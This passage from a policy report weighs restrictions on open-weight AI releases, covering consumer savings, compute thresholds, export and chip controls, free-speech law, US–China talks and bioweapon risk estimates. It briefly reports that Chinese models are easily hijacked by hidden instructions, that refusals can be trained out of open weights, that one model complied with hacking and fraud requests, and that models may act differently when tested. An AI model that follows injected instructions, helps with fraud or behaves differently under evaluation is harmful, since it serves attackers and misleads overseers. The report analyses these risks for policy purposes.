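The second calculation removed the open models and moved each one's users to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well. Total spending would have risen by only 1.0% to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year across the market.

A ban is closer to the situation in the second calculation. The $24.8 billion is savings that customers could have made but didn't, so under a ban they would lose only the chance to make them later. Some of the savings may not be real, because a customer may prefer a supplier it can sue, or may have spent months adapting its software to the way one model behaves. Nagle and Yue also point out that customers could make some of the savings by switching to a newer, cheaper closed model.

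The smaller figure, however, doesn't count models that people run on their own machines, customised models, or what developers learn from one another's work. It also depends on closed developers keeping their prices the same after losing their cheapest competitors. If they had charged 10% more, customers would have paid about $3.4 billion extra in 2025, roughly three to ten times the direct saving. Much of that would be a transfer from customers to developers, but society as a whole loses when the higher price stops somebody from using AI.

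### Use and prices in 2026

Open models have become much more popular since that study. By July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on the model marketplace OpenRouter, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026), a post on an investor's blog, puts the open share of OpenRouter's traffic at 69.1% in one week, counting only models that OpenRouter names. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, estimated in July that open models handle only about a third of AI use and earn 4% of the revenue.

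If open models' share of the whole market had risen from 21% to 69% and nothing else had changed, the direct saving would now be about $1.2 billion to $4.1 billion a year. Growth in the market would increase it. But OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market because, as Nagle told MIT Sloan, its users are more willing to use open models. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put one into a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models.

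The effect of open models on closed developers' prices may matter more than the direct saving, but it is harder to measure. Carey writes in *Mozilla Report* that the price of GPT-4-level answers fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, and that Mozilla attributes this largely to open weights. Open weights probably deserve less credit than that, because better algorithms and chips would have cut prices anyway, and closed developers compete with one another by selling small, cheap models.

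### How much of the value is above the threshold?

A ban above 10^25 FLOP would have preserved nearly all the savings that Nagle and Yue measured. They trace much of the potential saving to six open models: DeepSeek's R1 and V3, Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The table uses the usual rule of thumb to estimate training compute for four of them, for the Korean model A.X K2 and, for comparison, for Llama 3.1 405B.

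| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.5 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3 235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

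DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The gpt-oss model activates only about 5 billion parameters, so it would have needed more than 300 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. The rule of thumb for estimating training compute leaves out some of the computation in later stages of training, but these models are well below the threshold.

In mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI listed 33 models that developers had probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. At least four of them had public weights by the end of that summer: Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2 and xAI's Grok-2. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and both were closed at the time. A ban at 10^26 FLOP would therefore have had almost no effect in 2025, either in what users lost or in what it prevented.

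Kimi K3 may be the first very popular open model of 2026 above the lower threshold. It would have passed 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion training tokens, only slightly more than the 15.5 trillion reported in *Kimi K2* (2025). Moonshot probably used more for K3, because *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes an effort to expand the first stage of training, a stage that Moonshot thought other open developers had neglected.

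Developers can still build capable open models below the threshold. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 23 billion active parameters and would have to be trained on 72 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, twice as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. In its developers' tests, it was the best or second-best open model on most agentic and programming tasks when it came out in November. It lagged mainly in expert-level science, where GLM-5.2 was far ahead of other open models on one test. Users limited to models like this one could automate most office work and programming, but would have to pay a closed developer for help with the hardest scientific problems.

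However, a fixed threshold will cover a growing share of the value of open models. If the compute used to train the best open models grows fivefold a year, as it has for the largest training runs, successors to Kimi K2 (released in July 2025) would pass 10^25 FLOP around April 2026 and 10^26 FLOP around September 2027.

Some models above a threshold would stay closed even without a ban. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model in which developers generally prefer to close their AI models as performance rises, because they can earn more by selling access. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs. Developers who release their weights are therefore counting on later returns, such as a large community building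 on their work. A ban on releasing their next, larger model could reduce those returns and so discourage them from releasing smaller ones too.

A ban could also leave the remaining legal models worse than they would otherwise be, because developers use large open models to train small ones. Counterpoint Research notes that DeepSeek used R1's answers to improve six smaller models, and that Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 in the early stages of refining Inkling. It also cites a Hugging Face count of more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Leading closed developers generally forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so small models would improve more slowly if nobody could publish a large one.

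### Private use

Organisations that run a model on their own machines keep their data from the developer, but the largest models are expensive to run this way. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $300,000, or $200,000 for a compressed version. The figure for DeepSeek V3 is $256,000. At the same price per chip, the 64 chips Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $2 million. By contrast, a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer.

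Individuals and small clinics that want privacy mostly use models far below the threshold, which a ban would not affect. It would mainly affect hospital groups, banks and ministries that can afford the hardware for larger models or rent dedicated machines. Some of them have few alternatives. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical work, which can rule out an American company's servers. Closed developers can partly meet this need by installing their models on a customer's premises, as Google does with Gemini. The customer then keeps its data on site but still depends on Google for the licence and updates.

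### Countries without their own frontier developers

The export controls that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline in June 2026 gave American allies a strong reason to want weights they could keep. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that the controls required Anthropic to get a licence before offering the models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

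Most countries can't replace open-weight models with their own. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic computers, pool resources with their neighbours, and keep open-weight models as a hedge. They warn that this hedge is "more politically exposed than is commonly assumed". The best open models come from China, whose government could stop further releases. Other countries would keep the copies they had, but those would soon fall behind newer models.

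South Korea shows what a rich country of moderate size can do alone. The telecommunications company SK Telecom developed A.X K2 as part of a government programme to reduce reliance on foreign closed models. According to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the company planned for about 70 days of training on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. The model matches or beats strong open-weight rivals in mathematics and Korean, but does less well on other tasks. At the same rate, those chips would need about 14 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold at that level would leave Korea free to publish its model for now.

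Countries that rely on imported weights would lose more, and how much they lose would depend on which governments impose the ban. If the United States acted alone, foreign users would lose the strongest American open models and become more dependent on Chinese ones.

### Safety research that needs the weights

Some safety research is impossible through an ordinary closed interface. Researchers have to read or change the weights to find out how a model represents a lie, or how much training it takes to remove its refusals. The experiments on filtering, unlearning and tamper resistance all depended on access to the weights.

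But researchers rarely use the largest models for this work. The main tests in *TamperBench* used models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion. Even after DeepSeek published R1, researchers studying reasoning models seem to have mostly chosen its small distilled versions or Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter QwQ. Cost is one reason. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 405B requires 3.25 terabytes of memory, which would take about 41 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth $1 million. A ban above 10^25 FLOP would have affected almost none of this research. Even the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, at 6.3 × 10^24, is below the threshold.

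This is changing as rented computers and better software make larger models easier to study. *TamperBench* already includes preliminary tests on two larger models. Some of the most important questions concern large models, such as whether a capable model can work out what a filter removed from its training data, or whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. A small model may lack the ability researchers want to study. Small models keep improving and may show the same behaviour a year or two later, but by then developers will have deployed much stronger models.

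Governments could preserve much of this research under a ban by requiring developers to give outside researchers deep access to closed models. British and American officials tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, so evaluation can sometimes happen before a release. But if developers chose the researchers, they could turn away their critics. Public weights let anyone check a safety claim without asking permission, which few voluntary schemes allow.

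### Would a restriction delay the gains from advanced AI?

Advanced AI might cure diseases and make people much richer, so many people could die because of a delay. Nick Bostrom gave an extreme version of this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that if humanity could eventually settle other star systems, every second of delay would prevent an enormous number of possible lives. But he concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because extinction would prevent all of those lives. By his estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. His conclusion assumes that creating future people counts as much as saving existing ones. People who are ill today have a much stronger interest in speed.

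The economist Charles Jones considered a more ordinary trade-off in *The AI Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth but also carries some chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

g > δ × v

where g is the annual growth that AI brings, δ is the annual chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The left side is what people gain from another year of AI, and the right side is what they can expect to lose.

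Jones uses 10% growth, a 1% risk, and a v of about 6 for the United States today. The gain is 10% of a year's consumption and the expected loss is 6%, so society should continue. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less need for extra money, and society should stop when v reaches 10.

How long society should continue with AI before stopping depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should continue for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold at a 33% cumulative risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as Jones assumes in another version, society should stop after about four and a half years, having run a 4% risk. He also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would lengthen their lives, since it would then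 reduce one risk of death while adding another.

These arguments are about whether to build and use advanced AI. A release restriction lets companies do both, so it sacrifices the gains only to the extent that publishing weights speeds progress or brings AI to more people. If a restriction lowered the risk of extinction without reducing growth, the optimal period of AI use in Jones's model would be longer. Lowering that risk, δ, from 1% to 0.9% would raise the stopping point from a v of 10 to 11.1 and extend the period of use from 40 years to 51. It is uncertain whether restricting weights would lower the risk at all.

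The loss from slower adoption could be real but much smaller than the loss from halting AI. If a restriction made 5% of users wait six months for abilities everyone else already had, the loss would be 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, of the loss from delaying everyone by a year. Open weights help AI spread because other companies can host the models on their own computers, as Krywko reports. Lambert expects the market for open models to grow more slowly than the closed one and to follow the wider adoption of AI, according to Interconnects. On that view, a restriction would mostly affect people and businesses that adopt AI late.

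Open developers also learn from one another. SK Telecom's A.X K2 uses DeepSeek's methods for handling long documents, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 builds on several DeepSeek designs. But developers can share such methods in papers and code, which a rule about weights wouldn't have to cover. Moonshot released a technical report and three pieces of training software along with K3's weights, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. A company that couldn't publish its weights might see less reason to share its methods and code.

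Open weights could slow frontier AI development by reducing what leading companies earn. Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that Kimi K3's low price raised doubts about how long American developers could charge so much for their best models. Woodward and Rogoyski say most of these developers have debts, relative to income, that few other industries would tolerate. If lower earnings forced them to train fewer large models, a ban on open weights would bring advanced AI sooner. That would give people who want advanced AI as soon as possible a reason to support the ban, and people who fear rapid progress a reason to oppose it.

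Cheap competitors might instead push the leading companies to train new models faster, since customers will pay high prices only for something they can't get elsewhere. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so it isn't clear whether restricting releases would delay advanced AI or speed it up.

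## Could a restriction be enforced?

A restriction's costs and the harm it prevents both depend on who obeys it. A government could restrict its own developers, foreign developers, the companies that host models or rent out computers, or the people who use the models. Each group requires a different legal tool, and the groups a government fears most are not the easiest to control.

| Target | Main legal tools in the United States | Who could evade them | Cost of evasion |
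|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic developers | A law or licensing rule on publication | A company that moves abroad, or an employee who leaks the weights | Moving staff and computers, or risking prosecution |
| Foreign developers | Entity List, sanctions, chip controls | Any developer whose own government lets it publish | Worse access to American chips, money and customers |
| Hosts and cloud companies | Commerce Department rules on foreign technology | Customers who switch to a host abroad | Little more than opening a new account |
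| Users | Government purchasing rules, or a ban on use | Anyone with a copy of the weights and a machine that can run them | For Kimi K3, about $190 an hour in rented chips |

The last figure is based on the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for K3, at $3 per chip-hour. Many smaller models run on a computer the user already owns.

### Developers at home

Domestic developers are the easiest to enforce a restriction against, because they have offices, bank accounts and staff that a court can reach. In June 2026, as Khawam describes, a single Commerce Department directive took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline. This worked because Anthropic still controlled the weights, and the directive could not have taken the models offline once the weights had been published.

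A company could escape a ban by moving abroad, but it would have to take its researchers and computers with it. Leaking a model's weights is much easier. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. A ban on publication would therefore also need rules on how securely developers store their weights.

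The federal government once wrote a licensing rule for weights, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, a developer needed a licence to send these weights to any other country. Officials would normally approve transfers to a short list of allies and refuse the rest.

Published weights were exempt because American export law doesn't cover technology that is already public. A developer needed permission to send a closed model to a customer in Brazil, but could publish the same model worldwide without it. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the exemption for leaving most open development outside the controls. The Commerce Department justified it on the grounds that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being.

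The department also exempted closed models less advanced than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when a stronger model was free to download. It did cover some closed models built from open ones, if the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model. The first threshold was the higher of the two until an open model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

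The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. On November 19, 2026, it formally rescinded most of the rule, including the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A new export rule that did cover publication would work differently from ordinary export controls. According to a Just Security article opposing blanket bans on software exports, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the model, which would end open access without doing much about domestic misuse.

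### Are weights speech?

Any American rule against publishing weights would probably be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects speech. The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish encryption software abroad, and a mathematician named Daniel Bernstein sued. A panel of federal appeals judges ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before anyone has heard it. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

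Weights fit this reasoning less well. Programmers write source code for other programmers to read, but no person writes a model's weights, and people learn very little from looking at them. Courts can also uphold restrictions on what a program does even if they accept that it is speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs on these grounds.

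The free-speech protections that Vagle wants in any licensing scheme could follow *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court ruling on film censorship. It required the censor to decide quickly, get a court's approval promptly, and carry the burden of proof. A short hold for testing could meet the first two conditions. The third conflicts with the case for restriction. Supporters of restriction want developers to prove that a model is safe, but if courts applied *Freedman* to weights, officials would have to prove that the model was dangerous.

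Measures against foreign models are also open to legal challenge because the emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020, when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok. Congress later passed a TikTok law, which the Supreme Court upheld. A restriction on Chinese weights would therefore probably be safer from challenge if Congress enacted it than if a president ordered it.

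### Developers abroad

In 2026, American officials mainly threatened Chinese developers with the Entity List and sanctions, neither of which bars a company in China from publishing anything.

The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* explains that an Entity List designation requires American suppliers to get a licence before they sell to the named firm. It does not restrict what the firm itself supplies. Axios' sources expected a listing to cut off American access to a Chinese lab's models, but the experience of Zhipu (now Z.ai) suggests otherwise. Zhipu has kept publishing GLM models since it was listed in January 2025, and two American coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, built its models into their products, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. A listing mostly makes it harder for the developer to get chips and makes cautious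 companies nervous.

Sanctions would go further, because they generally forbid Americans to do any business with the target. They could hurt Moonshot more than most open developers because of K3's licence. A company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A large American host couldn't sign that agreement with a sanctioned company, so it would have to drop the model or break the licence. Sanctions would have much less effect on a model whose licence doesn't require a separate agreement or payment.

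Washington has been reluctant to use either tool. By June 2026 an interagency panel had cleared DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms for listing, but the administration held back for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and trying to obtain American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia (Malay Mail, 2026). In July, talks about listing Moonshot were still preliminary, according to Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*.

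### Hosts, customers and Amodei's objection

A government can forbid its own companies to host or use a published model, even though it can't delete every copy. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes to do this through the Commerce Department's programme on foreign information technology. The department used the programme in 2024 to ban the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, because Russian law could force the company to cooperate with the intelligence services. In January 2025 it used the same powers against a whole category, connected-vehicle technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. For AI models, the department could name individual developers such as Moonshot, as it did with Kaspersky, or set technical criteria based on published tests, as it did for vehicles.

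A restriction would be fairly easy to enforce against large companies, which answer to auditors and insurers and could lose government contracts. Even a non-binding official warning might lead their lawyers to advise against using a model. One source told Axios in July that Washington was already relying on purchasing rules, Entity List threats and public pressure, and called this "slower and more durable" than a ban.

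Amodei objects that the businesses such a rule would stop are not the ones planning attacks. This objection is hard to answer if the rule is meant to prevent cyberattacks or biological weapons. At half a byte per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A gang can get a private copy from abroad and rent chips where nobody asks what they are for.

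His objection applies less to people who don't keep a private copy. Many low-skilled users reach large open models through a hosting company, and American hosts would have to refuse them. Some would give up, but others would switch to a foreign host within minutes, and American investigators would lose records that an American host might have kept. It is unclear whether the restriction would reduce attacks at all. Requiring hosts to watch for abuse instead would preserve those records. Truth on the Market, which opposes export controls, also says the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse.

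A hosting ban makes more sense if the danger is to the businesses that use the models. CAISI has found that Chinese models are unusually easy to hijack with instructions hidden in the text they read. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Such flaws could harm a bank or a defence contractor even if nobody misused the model. But these defects are specific to particular models and can't be predicted from training compute. An American model might have them too, and a better-tested Chinese model might not.

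Publishing test results could deal with much of this without a ban. Microsoft's documentation says that models it hosts but doesn't sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would pay for CAISI to evaluate models regularly. With published results, customers could compare hosts, and officials would have evidence if they later wanted to restrict a particular model.

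### Moving users to foreign models

If the United States banned only its own developers from publishing large models, most people who wanted one would turn to Chinese models. China already mostly holds the lead in open models that Brookings wants the United States to keep. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide use of Chinese models leads developers to improve them, which attracts more users. A ban on American releases would strengthen that loop.

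The models that replaced restricted ones would often have weaker safeguards. In CAISI's tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online fraud, such as hijacking webcams and running romance scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The difference hardly matters for skilled attackers, who can remove the refusals from any open model. It matters more for people who act on impulse and for businesses that use a model without modifying it.

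The number of people a domestic ban would push towards Chinese models depends on the threshold. American developers have published few models above 10^25 FLOP, and those had mostly fallen behind Chinese ones by 2026, so a ban at that level would have displaced few users that year. It would displace more if American companies were about to catch up, which the administration says it wants, because it would stop them from releasing the models meant to win users back.

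A government could try to prevent displacement by banning both the publication of open weights and the hosting of foreign models. American businesses would then lose access to both, though they could still buy closed models. Users in other countries could still choose Chinese weights, and some could use them to attack American targets such as hospitals.

### Chips as an indirect limit

A country that can't forbid foreign developers to publish models can still make it harder for them to train models. Amodei argues that China makes too few advanced chips to overtake American developers without American hardware. Controls on chip exports would therefore limit the models that Chinese companies could publish.

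Chinese companies have often got around the controls by renting chips in other countries. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that Moonshot had used a cluster in Thailand as well as chips it had obtained directly. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China.

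The rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence for advanced chips going into any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. Centres linked into one system count as one. Exports of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, unless the customer is American-owned.

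Twelve million units is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years for 10^26. If the rule works, a Chinese developer could still rent enough computing abroad to pass the EU's threshold slowly, but would need chips at home, or smuggled ones, to go much further. Data centres already above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue those services, so the rule's effect won't be clear before the spring of 2027.

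Chip sales can also carry conditions on what the buyer trains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), since withdrawn, required approved data centres to get permission before training a controlled model for a company from outside a list of allied countries. It also treated some weights produced abroad on American chips as subject to American law. Its data-centre conditions expressly did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code", but a future government could use the same approach to forbid publication above a threshold.

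Chip controls may also make Chinese developers more willing to publish. Webster points out that companies short of chips struggle to serve customers while training their next model, and publishing the weights lets other companies serve them instead. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, likewise see China's support for open weights as a response to its lack of computing power. Leading Chinese founders say this shortage leaves the country about two years behind. So the controls probably delay the most capable Chinese models but increase the chance that developers publish the ones they train. Better algorithms also limit how long this strategy can work, because they keep reducing the number of chips a given ability requires.

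### What Beijing has done

China's government could stop the release of Chinese open-weight models far more effectively than the US government can. Webster has no doubt that China's government has this power, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models have brought China influence abroad and put pressure on American companies' prices.

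In July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). Nine days after that news broke, Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in a speech.

By August, Cheung and Wang thought Chinese policy was moving towards three tiers. Developers could freely release models with basic abilities, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Developers could hardly release the weights of models in the last tier, since anyone with a copy could send it abroad.

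On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

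China's draft export rules exempt technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This implies that some open releases would need a licence. If so, the rules would go further than the Diffusion Rule, under which publication removed the need for a licence. The draft also exempts access through websites and programming interfaces, which is almost the reverse of American practice in June, when the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use Anthropic's hosted models.

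CNAS sees the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*. The public consultation closed on November 15. CNAS may be right, but much depends on how officials apply the draft. Little would change if the ministry approved nearly every open-source application within days, but a policy of refusing any model good at finding vulnerabilities would have blocked GLM-5.3.

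Developers have also restricted releases for their own reasons. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, which Webster attributes mainly to its interest in selling cloud computing. It resumed publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. Z.ai's short delay of GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a Chinese developer giving safety as the reason.

Webster expects Beijing to intervene only if security risks that it can't otherwise reduce outweigh the benefits. He thinks a cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model, or a demonstration that a model could help someone make a pathogen, could prompt it to act. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches its own internet closely. Chinese officials may also believe they can wait, since American companies would probably encounter any new danger first. Waiting is reasonable for dangers that appear gradually,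 but if the first warning is a serious attack, the weights that made it possible may already be public.

### Could Washington and Beijing agree?

A rule that bound both countries would cover most of the developers that matter. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They had earlier agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement limits what companies may publish, but the governments could use the reporting channel to warn each other about a dangerous model before its release.

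An agreement not to publish certain models would be easier to monitor than most arms-control agreements, because a government can't publish weights in secret. Proving who was responsible would be harder, since a company could leak a model anonymously and blame thieves. The two sides would also have to agree on which models the agreement covered. Developers often don't disclose their training compute. Anyone can test a model once it is public, but by then it is too late to restrict it. The two sides would therefore need to share test results before release, and each would fear revealing its abilities to the other.

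The most plausible agreement is a narrow one on biological weapons, where Amodei sees room for cooperation. It could require developers to show that an open model gives no real help in making a pandemic virus. An agreement on hacking would be harder to reach because the two governments use cyberattacks against each other, and each would suspect that the rule was meant to preserve the other's advantage.

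American pressure on Chinese developers could make an agreement more or less likely. Washington might offer to relax chip controls in return for limits on publication, but the administration has already postponed Entity List action to protect relations with Beijing. It would also struggle to punish Moonshot for copying while asking the Chinese government for help with open weights.

Even a lasting agreement between the two countries would leave out developers in France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere. They have much less computing power, so few of their models would exceed a high threshold at first. But as training became more efficient, more of these developers could build a dangerous model. Within a few years, the two governments would need many more countries to join.

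## Weighing the costs and benefits with numbers

The costs and benefits of open release are hard to compare because they include deaths in a pandemic that may never happen, dollars saved on software, and safety research that depends on having the weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tried to weigh them in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He estimated that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, and concluded that releasing them would probably still do more good than harm.

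### From a small chance of a pandemic to a price

Greenblatt was writing in June 2025, soon after Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. He compared a world where developers publish the weights of models with this ability to one where nobody does and closed models have good safeguards against this kind of misuse. The 100,000 deaths are the difference between the two, averaged over many possible futures, since in most years nobody would die and in a very few years millions would.

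Covid-19 killed around 30 million people. Greenblatt thinks these open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which allows for the wider economic damage, so 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, or roughly 0.1% to 1% of world output. He doubts that publishing the weights adds that much to output if people could buy access to the same models anyway.

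Greenblatt's stated figures don't produce his total. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths gives 30,000 expected deaths, less than a third of 100,000. To reach his total, the added chance would have to be about 0.33% a year, or the pandemics worse than Covid-19. Greenblatt says that much of the risk comes from extreme cases, including a first attack that inspires many others. For example, a 0.15% chance of 30 million deaths and a 0.02% chance of 300 million would together give 105,000. His total is therefore possible, but it depends on rare disasters that he doesn't quantify.

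One commenter thought 0.1% was too low. Another, Vasco Grilo, calculated that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, equivalent to 2.36 million deaths a year today. Greenblatt's figure would add about 4% to that. The comparison makes his estimate look less extreme, but it doesn't show how many competent people would attempt an attack, which Greenblatt considers one of the biggest uncertainties.

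### Other estimates of the same danger

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates in stages the risk that lone attackers or very small groups will deliberately start an epidemic. It considers what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. Righetti estimates that the number of people able to engineer a virus would rise from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. The chance rises by a smaller factor than the number of people because he thinks the people AI had enabled would be less inclined to try than biologists with doctorates.

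Righetti's central estimate of yearly deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000. He puts the cost of the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, estimated a smaller increase, from 2,000 to 8,000.

The gap between Righetti and Greenblatt is smaller than it looks. Righetti's 14,000 is the middle of a range that runs from 1,200 to 305,000, whereas a cost-benefit calculation needs the average, which the worst cases pull up. If his uncertainty follows a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), then:

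average ≈ median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(305,000 / 1,200) / 3.29 ≈ 1.68

That gives an average of about 58,000 deaths with AI help. The same method gives 8,000 without it, so the average increase is about 50,000, or half of Greenblatt's figure.

Another check is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. If each epidemic killed 2.5 million people, as Righetti assumes, the extra 1.2 percentage points would mean an average of 30,000 more deaths a year, or 360,000 if each were as deadly as Covid-19.

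Some later evidence is more reassuring. The company Active Site ran a randomised trial in mid-2025 to measure how much language models help people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their risk estimates after seeing the results. They thought the risk would double if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful. Doubling the 0.3% baseline would add 0.3 percentage points, a quarter of the increase implied by the earlier survey.

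| Basis of the estimate | Extra deaths a year | Cost at $1–10 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, his total | 100,000 | $100 billion–1 trillion |
| Greenblatt, 0.1% × 30 million | 30,000 | $30–300 billion |
| Righetti, central estimate | 12,000 | $12–120 billion |
| Righetti, approximate average | 50,000 | $50–500 billion |
| Expert survey, 2.5 million deaths per epidemic | 30,000 | $30–300 billion |
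| Doubled baseline, 2.5 million deaths per epidemic | 7,500 | $7.5–75 billion |

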